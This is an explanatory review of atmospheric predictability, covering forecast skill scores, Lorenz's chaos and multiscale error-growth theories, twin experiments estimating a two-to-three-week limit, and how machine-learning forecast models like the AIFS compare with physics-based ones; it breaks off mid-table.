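# Weather Predictability in a Warming Climate and What It Means for Machine-Learning Forecast Models

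## How weather forecasts are made and how their skill is measured

Weather predictability measures how far ahead forecasters can know the state of the atmosphere. Every forecast starts from an imperfect estimate of the present weather, and the atmosphere amplifies the errors. A forecast therefore gets worse with lead time, the interval between its start and the moment it describes. In theory and simulations, day-to-day forecasts stop being useful at roughly two weeks. Studies differ on whether global warming makes errors grow faster. Neural networks trained on past weather now match or beat traditional models on many scores, but it is uncertain how well they will forecast weather unlike their training data.

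At the turn of the twentieth century, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed treating weather forecasting as an initial value problem, in which forecasters observe the current state of the atmosphere and use the laws of physics to calculate how it will change. The first computer runs, at Princeton in 1950, reproduced weather that had already happened, and a group in Stockholm made the first real-time forecasts in 1954. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) recount this slow start in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*. Much of the evidence on forecast skill since then comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation in Reading, England, which issued its first operational forecasts on 1 August 1979 (ECMWF, 2025).

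### The starting state

A forecast starts from an initial condition, an estimate of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid. Satellites, balloons and ground stations measure different things at different times and leave large gaps, so forecasting centres combine the measurements with a model, a procedure called data assimilation. The centre compares the observations with a short forecast started some hours earlier, which already gives a complete and fairly accurate picture of the present. It then searches for the state whose evolution over a window of several hours best fits both the forecast and the observations, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. A new forecast starts from that state, and the cycle repeats. ECMWF has used 4D-Var, the four-dimensional version of this method, since 1997.

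Gaps in observations can cause forecast errors far away. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 that misplaced the large waves in the westerly winds over Europe. They traced the error back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast and held that region close to its analysed state, the error over Europe fell by about half.

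Centres also produce reanalyses, which are gridded reconstructions of past weather, by running data assimilation over archived observations with a single fixed version of the model. ERA5, the European reanalysis, uses a model with a grid spacing of about 31 km. Although ERA5 resembles a set of observations, the model fills in values where measurements are sparse and only approximates processes smaller than the grid. ECMWF began producing ERA5's successor, ERA6, in March 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

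### Two ways to step the weather forward

Physics-based forecasting, also called numerical weather prediction, uses a model that steps the equations of atmospheric motion forward in time. The equations combine the conservation of momentum, mass and energy on a rotating planet with the ideal gas law. Nobody can solve them exactly, so the model computes the changes at grid points over short time steps. In 2015 a global forecast involved about half a billion points at each step. Turbulence near the ground, the rising air inside thunderstorms and the drag of small hills are too small for the grid to resolve, so the model represents them with parametrisations, formulas that estimate their average effect on each grid box. ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), now runs on a grid of about 9 km, which is too coarse to resolve an ordinary thunderstorm.

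A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network fitted to past weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the common recipe in one line:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the whole atmosphere at time t, N is the network, and the step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. Developers train the network on about 40 years of ERA5 data, adjusting its weights to bring its output for each state as close as possible to the state that followed. They often measure closeness by the mean absolute or mean squared error. To forecast further ahead, they feed the output back in as the next input. A ten-day forecast with a six-hour step takes forty passes through the network and orders of magnitude less computation than a physics-based run.

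The network contains no equations of motion and no explicit formula for thunderstorms. It learns whatever it reproduces of either from regularities in ERA5, which is itself produced with a physics-based model. Learned models in operation also depend on physics-based models for their starting states. ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), went into full operation in February 2025 and starts each forecast from the IFS analysis. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the IFS, which changed the character of that analysis. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they had to explore new training and fine-tuning strategies to keep the AIFS performing well.

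### Ensembles, spread and saturation

Because the initial condition is only an estimate, centres run a set of forecasts for the same time, called an ensemble. Its members start from slightly different states, within the known uncertainty of the analysis, and random changes to the model's physics represent the model's own errors. The spread is how far apart the members are, usually expressed as their standard deviation. In a well-tuned ensemble, the spread matches the error of the ensemble mean on average, so a large spread indicates an uncertain forecast. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 is an example of how ensembles can be useful. Alan Thorpe, then ECMWF's director-general, recalls in the anniversary book that the ensemble gave a significant probability of a severe windstorm in the north-eastern United States 9.5 days before landfall, when the storm had yet to form.

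Forecast errors stop growing once the forecast has lost all connection with the real weather. The forecast then differs from reality as much as two unrelated weather states for that season differ from each other. The error has reached saturation, and running the model further gives no information about the weather on a particular day.

How far ahead a forecast has skill depends on the quality of the model and the starting state. Practical predictability is how far ahead forecasts have skill with today's models and observations. Intrinsic predictability is how far ahead they could have skill with a perfect model and a tiny but nonzero starting error. Better models and observations can extend practical predictability up to the intrinsic limit, which the atmosphere sets. Both vary with the size of the weather system. According to the ECMWF user guide page *Forecast Error Growth*, forecasts capture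 small fronts well to about day 2, whole cyclones to about day 4, and the planetary waves that set the general weather pattern to about day 8. Systems are typically predictable for about twice their own timescale, according to the same page, and this might ultimately reach three times.

### Two scores, worked through

Most of the evidence on skill rests on two scores. Forecasters often apply them to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, about five and a half kilometres up, because its highs and lows trace the large-scale flow. Call the forecast height at a grid point f, the height in the later analysis a, and the seasonal norm c. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical size of the miss:

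RMSE = √( average of (f − a)² )

The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures how closely a forecast's departures from the climatological average match the observed departures. Without subtracting that average, even a poor forecast could correlate well with observations just by making the Arctic colder than Spain.

ACC = average of (f − c)(a − c) ÷ √( average of (f − c)² × average of (a − c)² )

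Take five grid points from west to east, with invented heights in metres:

| Point | Norm c | Observed a | Forecast f | Observed anomaly a − c | Forecast anomaly f − c | Error f − a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,520 | 5,620 | 5,570 | +100 | +50 | −50 |
| 2 | 5,510 | 5,560 | 5,610 | +50 | +100 | +50 |
| 3 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5,490 | 5,440 | 5,390 | −50 | −100 | −50 |
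| 5 | 5,480 | 5,380 | 5,430 | −100 | −50 | +50 |

The forecast correctly has a high in the west and a low in the east, but each centre is one point out of place. The squared errors add up to 10,000, their average is 2,000, and the RMSE is the square root of that, 44.7 m. The products of the two anomalies add up to 20,000, and the squares of each set of anomalies add up to 25,000, so the ACC is 20,000 ÷ 25,000 = 0.80.

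The two scores are closely related. Let A stand for the activity, the typical size of the anomalies, and suppose that it is the same in the forecast as in reality. Multiplying out (f − a)² then gives RMSE² = 2A² − 2A² × ACC, or

ACC = 1 − RMSE² ÷ (2A²)

In the example, A² is 5,000, so the formula gives 1 − 2,000 ÷ 10,000, which is again 0.80. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe et al., 2013) reports an activity of 94 m and an RMSE of 53 m for real six-day forecasts. With these values the formula gives an ACC of 0.84, close to the 0.83 reported in the paper.

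The same relation gives the error at key ACC values. At zero correlation, the RMSE is √2 times A, the saturation level, or about 133 m with Thorpe's activity. Always predicting the seasonal norm would give an error of exactly A, 94 m, and a model's error reaches that level when its ACC falls to 0.5. The usual threshold of useful skill, an ACC of 0.6, corresponds to an error of about 84 m. ECMWF (2015), in an appendix to its user guide, calls this threshold an empirical finding about how long forecasts keep some skill for the largest weather patterns.

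RMSE and ACC can both be misleading. Shrinking every forecast anomaly in the table by a fifth lowers the RMSE from 44.7 to 42.4 m, though the highs and lows are as misplaced as before and the ACC stays at 0.80. A forecast that damps the weather towards the norm can therefore look more accurate than a realistic one, which matters for learned models because their output tends to be smooth. For a given RMSE, the ACC is higher when the atmosphere has larger anomalies, so a quiet season can lower the ACC of an unchanged model.

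### How far ahead forecasts reach today

According to the current edition of ECMWF's user guide, the ACC typically falls to 0.6 at day 8 or 9 for the control run, the single forecast that starts from the best estimate of the initial condition, and around day 10 for the ensemble mean. Averaging removes the small features on which the members disagree, which for the 500 hPa height extends skill by almost two days over any individual member. The guide bases these figures on example curves covering July 2023 to June 2024.

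Machine-learning models have extended the range of skilful forecasts a little further. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the best of them are about a third of a day ahead of the IFS for single upper-air forecasts. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) later reported that the AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15% lower than the IFS's, for both single and ensemble forecasts.

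Such margins are small compared with the long-term improvement in forecasts. Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of lead time per decade over some forty years, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day one in 2005. According to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), a one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a three-day forecast in 1980. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, with its wide oceans and few weather stations, were less accurate than those for the northern hemisphere for years, but nearly caught up after 1999. Bauer and colleagues credit this to better use of satellite data through data assimilation.

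Haiden and colleagues found no clear recent improvement in the lead time at which the ACC of ECMWF's single forecast drops below 0.8, a stricter threshold than 0.6 that ECMWF has tracked since 1981. They attribute this partly to year-to-year variation in the weather and partly to the single forecast having improved less than the ensemble. Over the same period, the RMSE of the six-day forecast fell to its lowest value on record in both hemispheres, so a plateau in one score is weak evidence that forecasts have reached a limit.

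Something similar had happened before, when the ACC of ECMWF's six-day forecasts stayed flat for more than three years from the end of 2009. To explain this, Thorpe et al. used forecasts from the system behind an older reanalysis, ERA-Interim. Its model had not changed since 2007, so any change in its scores had to come from the weather or the observations. This system also did unusually well between mid-2009 and mid-2011, when large and persistent anomalies, with high pressure over the Arctic, made the weather easier to predict. The apparent pause therefore began at a time when the weather had temporarily raised scores. From 2001, the ERA-Interim system gained about 1.5 percentage points of ACC per decade, probably from better observations, while the operational model gained about 7.5. Most of the operational model's gain therefore came from better models and better assimilation.

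These scores do not show where the limit of predictability lies. Forecasts now have useful skill out to nine or ten days, several days short of the theoretical two weeks, but an ACC curve combines errors in the model with errors in the starting state and cannot show how much of the gap could be closed. The scores also do not show whether warming moves the limit. Forecasting systems improved as the planet warmed, and a few years of unusual weather were enough to hide that improvement, so a slow change in the atmosphere's own predictability would be easy to miss. It is also unclear whether learned models will stay reliable as the climate changes. Their training data cover about four decades of weather, and a good score on last year's forecasts is weak evidence of how a network will perform in heat or storms beyond anything in that record.

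## Theory: why small errors put an end to forecasts

To separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model, theorists assume the model is perfect and calculate how a small starting error would grow. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this in two ways in the 1960s. If errors always double at the same rate, better measurements can extend forecasts indefinitely, but if smaller errors double faster, there can be a limit beyond which better measurements no longer help.

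### Errors that double at a fixed rate

*Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) uses a very simplified model of convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below. Its three variables are the strength of the overturning (x), the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid (y), and the departure of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line (z).

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

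dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

The symbols σ, ρ and β are constants. Nothing in the equations is random, so the starting values determine everything that follows. Yet Lorenz found that runs starting from slightly different values can end up in considerably different states.

Lorenz's reasoning applies to weather as well as to convection. Temperatures and winds stay within bounds, so in the very long run the atmosphere must come close to some state it has been in before. If similar states stayed similar, the weather would then roughly repeat its history. Apart from the daily and yearly cycles, it does not, so similar states must move apart. Lorenz (1982) noted that this argument proves the atmosphere is unstable but does not show how far ahead the uncertainty becomes large.

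The range depends on how fast errors double. In the 1963 system, small errors grow exponentially on average, at a rate that does not depend on their size. This is sensitive dependence. If the doubling time is D, the starting error E₀ and the saturation error S, the forecast horizon is

T = D × log₂(S ÷ E₀)

If the starting error is 10% of saturation and errors double every two days, the error reaches saturation after 3.32 doublings (log₂ 10), so the forecast horizon is 6.6 days. Halving the starting error to 5% allows one more doubling and extends the horizon to 8.6 days. Each further halving adds another two days, without limit.

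The formula is a simplification, because errors slow down as they approach saturation. Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2025), in *Forecast error growth*, give the equation that Lorenz proposed in 1982 to describe this:

de/dt = a × e × (S − e)

Here e is the error and a is a constant. With the same two-day doubling time for small errors, an error that starts at 10% of saturation reaches 50% after 6.3 days and 90% after 12.7 days. Each halving of the starting error adds about two days to both times, so there is still no limit on how far ahead a forecast could reach.

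Extending forecasts is difficult in practice because each fixed gain in lead time requires the starting error to shrink by the same factor again. If errors double every two days, a 30-day horizon would need a starting error about 33,000 times smaller than saturation.

Error growth also depends on where the system starts. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) follows a small ring of starting points through Lorenz's 1963 equations. From one position the ring does not grow at all, while from another its points scatter across the whole range of possible states. Some weather situations are therefore predictable for longer than others, and any single figure for predictability is an average.

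### Errors that grow faster at smaller scales

The 1963 system has no large and small weather patterns, so it cannot show how an error in a cloud affects a storm a thousand kilometres wide. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, took up that problem. He divided atmospheric motion into 21 bands of wavelength, from 40,000 km, roughly the circumference of the Earth, down to 38 m. Each band has half the wavelength of the one above it. The error energy Z in band k follows the equation

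d²Z(k)/dt² = sum over all bands l of C(k, l) × Z(l)

The constants C(k, l) set how strongly an error in band l drives an error in band k. Lorenz calculated them from an equation for two-dimensional flow and an assumed distribution of wind energy across the bands. When the error in a band reached saturation, he held it there.

Lorenz then placed a tiny error at one of the shortest wavelengths. Shen, Pielke and Zeng (2024) report in *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* that the 38 m band saturated after 2.9 minutes and the 40,000 km band after 16.8 days. The longest wavelength saturated 6.7 days after the next longest. Lorenz observed that the gaps between successive bands shrank by a roughly constant factor toward shorter wavelengths, so they add up to a finite total even with infinitely many bands.

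In the early 1970s the meteorologist Douglas Lilly explained the factor using turbulence theory. An eddy's turnover time is the time its own wind takes to carry air across it. Lilly assumed that once an error has saturated eddies of one size, it needs about one turnover time to spoil the forecast of eddies twice as large.

The turnover time at each scale depends on the kinetic energy spectrum, E(k), which describes how the energy of the wind is divided among scales. The wavenumber k is the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so doubling k halves the wavelength. The typical wind speed at a scale is about √(k × E(k)), and the turnover time is the eddy's size divided by that speed:

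τ(k) ∝ k^(−3/2) × E(k)^(−1/2)

In three-dimensional turbulence, energy falls as k^(−5/3), which makes the turnover time proportional to k^(−2/3). Each halving of scale multiplies it by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. For example, if winds at a scale of 1,000 km are 10 m/s, winds at 1 km are about 1 m/s. The turnover time drops from 28 hours to 17 minutes. Starting from the largest scale, with turnover time τ₁, the total is

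τ₁ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.16 + …) = τ₁ ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ₁

Three quarters of this total comes from the three largest scales, so better knowledge of very small eddies extends the forecast very little. Shen and colleagues calculate that all the scales below 38 m would add only about 1.6 minutes to Lorenz's estimate.

If energy falls as k^(−3) instead, as it does in two-dimensional turbulence, the k in the turnover time cancels out. Winds at 1 km would then be only 1 cm/s, and air would take the same 28 hours to cross an eddy. Every halving of scale adds the same time:

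τ₁ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …), which has no limit

The real atmosphere has both spectra. Aircraft measurements show energy falling roughly as k^(−3) at wavelengths longer than about 400 km and as k^(−5/3) at shorter ones. An error that starts in the smallest eddies therefore spreads quickly up to a few hundred kilometres and then takes about the same time for each further doubling of scale. It reaches the largest weather systems after only a few such doublings, so the total time is still finite.

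### Two meanings of the butterfly effect

Lorenz's version of the butterfly effect comes from a 1972 talk about whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. The talk drew on the 1969 paper, though popular accounts trace the butterfly effect to the 1963 paper. In 2014 Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, and his colleagues Döring and Seregin proposed calling the 1969 result the "real butterfly effect" to distinguish it from sensitive dependence.

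Palmer explains the difference by what happens as the starting error shrinks towards zero. In the 1963 system, a forecast can stay accurate for any length of time if the starting error is small enough. In the 1969 theory, any error, however small, makes the forecast fail within a fixed time, so only a starting error of exactly zero would allow an unlimited forecast.

Palmer illustrates this with an imaginary forecasting centre that keeps buying faster computers. Its forecasts are good for seven days at first. Halving the grid spacing adds 3.5 days, halving it again adds 1.75 days, and the total never exceeds 14 days. He uses a factor of one half for simplicity, rather than 0.63.

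Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, give a formula for the same behaviour. They let the growth rate of an error rise as the error gets smaller:

growth rate = a × E^(−β)

With saturation set to 1, the horizon is (1 − E₀^β) ÷ (aβ), which approaches 1 ÷ (aβ) as the starting error goes to zero. They fitted the formula to published error growth rates from a US global forecast model and found a = 0.1 per day and β = 0.63. The table compares their formula with errors that double every two days.

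| Starting error, as a share of saturation | Horizon with two-day doubling | Horizon with Brisch and Kantz's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 days | 12.2 days |
| 1% | 13.3 days | 15.0 days |
| 0.1% | 19.9 days | 15.7 days |
| 0.01% | 26.6 days | 15.8 days |
| Approaching zero | No limit | 15.9 days |

The two columns describe different growth laws, so the useful comparison is how each changes from row to row. With steady doubling, each tenfold cut in the starting error adds 6.6 days. With the power law, the first cut adds almost three days, the second less than one, and the third only a few hours. The figure of 15.9 days is an extrapolation, because a forecast model with a fixed grid contains no eddies smaller than that grid, so its growth rate cannot keep rising forever.

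According to Palmer, nobody knew as of 2024 whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, have a finite prediction horizon in the strict sense. The butterfly effect in the atmosphere is therefore a well-supported physical argument rather than a theorem. Palmer also reports that a machine-learning forecast model failed to reproduce the effect.

### Where the two weeks came from

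The two-week limit is older than the 1969 model. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. Small errors doubled every five days in an early global model of the atmosphere by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa, and Charney's group extrapolated a limit of about two weeks from that rate.

If errors double every five days, a two-week limit corresponds to 2.8 doublings, which implies a starting error of about a seventh of saturation. Halving that error would have raised the estimate to 19 days. The 1966 estimate therefore depended on the accuracy of the starting state, unlike the intrinsic limit that Lorenz proposed in 1969.

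Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reported that newer global models generally gave doubling times of two to four days, shorter than the earlier estimate of five. With a three-day doubling time, the starting error implied by the 1966 estimate would reach saturation in just over eight days.

In the same paper, Lorenz described another way that errors limit forecasts. Errors in the smallest scales reach their maximum within a fraction of a day. After a day or so they have caused errors of about 1 °C and 1 m/s in the larger scales, even if forecasters measured those scales perfectly at the start. The larger-scale errors then double every three days, "just as if they had been present initially". He concluded that there was an absolute limit of "a few weeks", not specifically two.

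Other theoretical estimates also vary. Brisch and Kantz list values of 7 days from 1957, 10 days from 1967 and about 14 days from 1969. In the 1970s and 1980s, Lorenz reran his 1969 model with a spectral gap, a range of scales that contain little energy, and got about three weeks. Shen and colleagues also note that Lorenz's 1993 book on chaos credits the two-week limit to Charney's report and cites none of his own 1969 papers.

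### Objections to the 1969 model

The best-known objection to Lorenz's 1969 model is that it is inconsistent. Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow, which produces a k^(−3) spectrum, but assumed a k^(−5/3) spectrum in his main results. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, replaced his equation with one that does produce a k^(−5/3) spectrum, and the error still spread from small scales to large in much the same way. They concluded that the spectrum mattered more than the choice of equation, so the inconsistency does little to weaken Lorenz's result.

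Shen and colleagues also point out that the 1969 model is linear except where Lorenz stops error growth at saturation, so it is not chaotic. It has no dissipation, the process by which friction removes energy from small eddies, and no source of energy for storms. In the real atmosphere, midlatitude storms grow by baroclinic instability, drawing energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. This instability is a major cause of error growth at large scales, but a single-layer model has no such temperature contrast. The 16.8 days therefore cannot be a reliable estimate for the atmosphere.

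Shen and colleagues also checked the shrinking gaps that make the total finite. Lorenz had suggested that each gap was 2^(−2/3) times the one before. When they recalculated the exponent from his table, it varied between 0.50 and 2.17 and averaged about 0.74 with one outlier removed. This weakens the link with turbulence theory. The total is still finite, because an exponent of 0.74 shrinks the gaps faster, making the total about 2.5 times the first gap instead of 2.7. But they point out that any constant shrinking factor produces a finite total, so Lorenz partly assumed the result when he extended the pattern to infinitely many scales.

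Another of their arguments is less convincing. Lilly's sum includes only the wavenumbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Shen and colleagues show that the sum becomes infinite if it includes every whole wavenumber, which they consider more realistic. But a turnover time is the time an error needs to spread to a scale twice as large, and the wavenumbers in between share that time. Adding a full turnover time for each of them counts the same time repeatedly.

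According to *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001), the full nonlinear interactions in two-dimensional flow can make the largest motions more predictable. This is a good reason to distrust a linear model at large scales, but it applies less to motions smaller than a few hundred kilometres, where the atmosphere has the k^(−5/3) spectrum.

### Do errors climb from small scales to large?

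In an experiment in his 1969 paper, Lorenz put an error of the same absolute size at the longest wavelength instead of a very short one, and predictability disappeared just as quickly. Hardly anyone had noticed this experiment until Durran and Gingrich (2014) drew attention to it in *Atmospheric Predictability*. The result differs from the usual picture of the butterfly effect, in which an error fills the smallest eddies and then spreads to larger scales.

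Durran and Gingrich repeated this with an improved version of the model. The large-scale error quickly spread down to the smallest scales and saturated them, then spread back up to larger scales much as if it had started at the smallest ones. Because large weather systems contain far more energy than small eddies, a tiny relative error in the large systems can affect a forecast as much as a huge one in the eddies. An error equal to 0.2% of the energy at 400 km has about the same effect as a 100% error at 10 km. The error from butterflies all over the world flapping in time, at a scale of 10 cm, is equivalent to an error of a billionth of one per cent at 400 km.

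They then looked at more realistic forecasts, using 100-member ensembles for two winter storms on the US East Coast. The ensembles began with most of their error at the largest scales, and it grew substantially there within six hours, without first having to spread up from smaller scales. In the simple model, removing all starting errors below 400 km made virtually no difference after six hours. Removing the errors above 400 km instead about tripled the time the error at 100 km took to reach a third of its saturation value. For today's forecasts, large-scale errors matter much more than small-scale ones.

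Several studies went further and concluded that errors grow "up-amplitude", meaning at all scales at once instead of spreading from small to large. *Upscale versus "Up-Amplitude" Growth of Forecast-Error Spectra* (Rotunno, Snyder and Judt, 2023) argues that this appearance can come from how researchers calculate the spectrum. Many measure wavelengths along east–west lines and average the results over latitude. A short wave whose crests run nearly east–west looks very long along such a line, so errors of a single small size seem to be spread evenly over all the longer wavelengths.

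Tests on artificial fields with known sizes demonstrated this. The next step was to reanalyse a global simulation in which Judt had compared runs from nearly identical starts, this time grouping waves by their true wavelength in any direction. In the first 12 hours the peak error moved from the smallest scales towards larger ones, as the theory predicts for a k^(−5/3) spectrum. Between days 5 and 10 it stayed at a wavelength of about 4,000 km and grew at a constant rate, as expected for k^(−3). Unlike in the theory, the error began moving to larger scales before any scale had saturated across the globe, perhaps because it had already saturated locally inside thunderstorm regions.

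This reply shows that the climb does occur when the starting error is tiny, but it does not answer Durran and Gingrich's point about practical forecasts. Their simple-model experiments do not depend on averaging along east–west lines, and real starting states do contain large-scale errors. The dispute also matters little for the length of the predictability limit, because Rotunno and colleagues get the same saturation time from both ways of calculating the spectrum.

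### What survives

The objections weaken the numbers more than the general argument. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in them saturate sooner and improvements to the starting state bring diminishing returns. This argument needs only a k^(−5/3) spectrum at small scales, which aircraft have measured, and a reasonable link between eddy turnover time and how fast errors grow. The link is the weaker assumption. Shen and colleagues cite simulations by Lloveras, Tierney and Durran in which the time errors took to grow at a given scale was not proportional to the turnover time.

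Friction smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the series stops there, and errors too small to disturb the smallest eddies should double at a fixed rate. In principle, this is sensitive dependence again, with no strict limit on forecasts. But if Lorenz's series continues down to a millimetre, the doubling time is roughly a twentieth of a second, and extending the forecast by one day would require halving the starting error more than a million times.

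Theory does not settle how long the limit is. If large weather systems have a turnover time of 28 hours, and the spectrum follows k^(−3) from 4,000 km down to 400 km and k^(−5/3) below that, the limit is about six turnover times, or one week. This assumes that an error needs one turnover time to reach the next scale. If it needs two, the limit is two weeks, and turbulence theory is not precise enough to choose between them. A reviewer of Shen and colleagues' paper also pointed out that flaws in the 1969 model are not evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable for longer. Estimating the limit in days requires models that contain storms, clouds and temperature contrasts.

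## Twin experiments: how far ahead a near-perfect forecast could reach

Meteorologists estimate the limit of predictability by running a physics-based model twice from almost identical starting states and timing how long the difference between the runs takes to level off. Most of these twin experiments put the limit for midlatitude weather at two to three weeks. They also suggest that better starting states could add at most four or five days to today's forecasts.

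### How a twin experiment works

Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, used a global model with a 4 km grid spacing, fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. The model started from a real weather state in October 2012 and ran for a day so that small features could form. Judt treated the next 20 days of the run as the true weather. Judt then copied the model's state at the start of those 20 days, added random noise of about 0.01 °C to the temperature everywhere, and ran the copy forward. Two more copies started five and ten days later.

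The difference between a copy and the original run is the forecast error. Judt measured it as an energy:

E = ½ × [Δu² + Δv² + (c ÷ T₀) × ΔT²]

Δu and Δv are the differences in eastward and northward wind, and ΔT is the difference in temperature. The heat capacity of air, c, and a fixed reference temperature, T₀, put the temperature term in the same units as the wind terms. The error saturates when E reaches twice the energy of the usual departures from the seasonal norm. Judt used 30 years of reanalysis to calculate the energy of these departures.

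Both runs use the same model, so none of the difference between them comes from model error. The original run does not have to match the real weather. In Judt's original run, Hurricane Sandy formed in the Caribbean but then followed the wrong track, which did not matter for the experiment.

The weakness of the method is that it uses a model in place of the atmosphere. If the model's clouds respond too slowly to small changes, errors grow too slowly and the estimated limit is too long. This happened in early models, whose errors doubled in five days. According to Judt, the doubling time has since fallen to 1.2 to 1.7 days as models became more realistic.

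### From thunderstorms to the jet stream

In 2007 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used simulations of an idealised midlatitude storm to describe three stages by which a tiny error spreads. First, the error shifts individual thunderstorm cells, so within hours the two runs have showers in different places. Second, the showers release heat in different places, and gravity waves, which are ripples in the air driven by buoyancy, carry the disturbance outwards. The Earth's rotation turns part of this disturbance into lasting winds in balance with the pressure pattern. Third, the errors in these balanced winds grow with midlatitude storms through baroclinic instability.

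Zhang's group used a 10 km grid, which barely represents thunderstorms. Selz and Craig tested the three-stage account in *Upscale Error Growth in a High-Resolution Simulation of a Summertime Weather Event* (2015), simulating real weather over Europe in July 2007 with a 2.8 km grid and noise of 0.01 °C. At first, error energy doubled about every 20 minutes, but only where rain was falling. Growth there stopped within 3 to 10 hours, and the error then spread outwards at the speed of a gravity wave. Over about 20 hours, growth at scales above 1,000 km slowed to a doubling about every eight hours. The results matched the three stages, but every run used identical conditions at the edges of the regional model, so the experiment could not show when the weather as a whole becomes unpredictable.

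Later work supports the first stage more firmly than the other two. *When tiny convective spread affects a midlatitude jet* (Groot and Riemer, 2025) reports that Baumgart and colleagues found in 2019 that convection dominates error growth for the first 12 hours on average, and air flowing out of storm tops dominates for the next 36. They suggested that this outflow pushes the jet stream sideways, and that the resulting errors then grow mainly through interactions between eddies, as in Lorenz's 1969 model, rather than through baroclinic instability.

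Groot and Riemer followed three storm systems over Europe in June 2019, using 50 forecasts whose starting errors were a thousandth of today's. Only one system went through the full sequence. The outflow of the second disturbed the winds nearby but hardly affected the jet stream, which was unusually straight there. The third showed almost nothing beyond the first stage. The sequence therefore describes an average, and a thunderstorm's effect on the large-scale weather may depend on where it sits relative to the jet. Their model represented thunderstorms with a formula that underestimates error growth, so it may have missed weaker effects.

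Thunderstorms also help explain why errors can seem to grow at all scales at once. Lloveras, Tierney and Durran simulated cyclones in *Mesoscale Predictability in Moist Midlatitude Cyclones Is Not Sensitive to the Slope* (2022) and found that small errors concentrate in narrow bands of rain along fronts. A narrow band is a combination of waves of many lengths, so an error inside it grows at all those wavelengths together. Over 36 hours, the growth did not depend on the slope of the energy spectrum or the wavelength of the starting error.

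### Where the limit falls

In Judt's experiment, error energy grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the first two days. It initially doubled in less than an hour, so halving the starting noise would have gained less than an hour of predictability. From about day 2 to day 13, errors grew with midlatitude storms and doubled roughly every 1.6 days. They saturated on day 17. Only one pair of runs lasted long enough to show this, so Judt states the limit as two to three weeks. Errors in the surface wind and the 500 hPa height saturated on the same day, but errors in the stratosphere had not saturated by day 20.

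Judt reanalyzed these runs by latitude in *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions* (2020). The limit was a little over two weeks in the midlatitudes and polar regions but more than 20 days in the tropics, probably because the large waves that travel along the equator amplify errors less than midlatitude storms do. The runs ended at day 20, so the tropical limit is only a lower bound, and it comes from a single period.

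Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), ran two sets of ten-member ensembles with ECMWF's 9 km model. Both sets covered 20 days from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. One set started with the realistic uncertainty of ECMWF's analysis, and the other with a tenth of that error amplitude (1% of the error energy). The members became as different as unrelated states after 10 to 12 days with realistic errors and after 14 to 15 days with the smaller ones. The ACC of the 500 hPa height fell to 0.6 at about 10 days in the first set and 13 to 15 days in the second.

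Forecasts for 8 January 2016, when northern Europe was unusually cold, illustrate saturation. The 15-day control forecast missed the cold, and an ensemble member that started with a tenth of today's error put extreme cold over most of the United States instead. Errors saturated much sooner for smaller weather systems, in less than 3 days at scales below 200 km, less than 5 days below 400 km and less than 10 days below 1,000 km.

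Zhang and colleagues also ran one pair of ten-day forecasts with a 3 km US model. The errors grew at about the same rate as in the ECMWF ensembles, which suggests that the result does not depend heavily on the choice of model.

Simulating thunderstorms directly requires a fine grid, which takes so much computing that these experiments cover few dates. In 2019 Tobias Selz, of LMU Munich, covered more dates by using a coarser model with a stochastic convection scheme, which represents thunderstorms with a partly random formula. For each of 12 dates spread over a year, Selz ran five forecasts that differed only in their random thunderstorms. Midlatitude errors reached 80% of saturation after about 17 days.

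| Experiment | How the model represents thunderstorms | Starting difference | Measure of lost predictability | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judt, 2018 | Mostly directly, on a 4 km grid | Noise of 0.01 °C | Full saturation, global average | 17 days in one pair; stated as 2 to 3 weeks |
| Judt, 2020, same runs | As above | As above | Separate limit for each latitude zone | Tropics over 20 days; elsewhere a little over 2 weeks |
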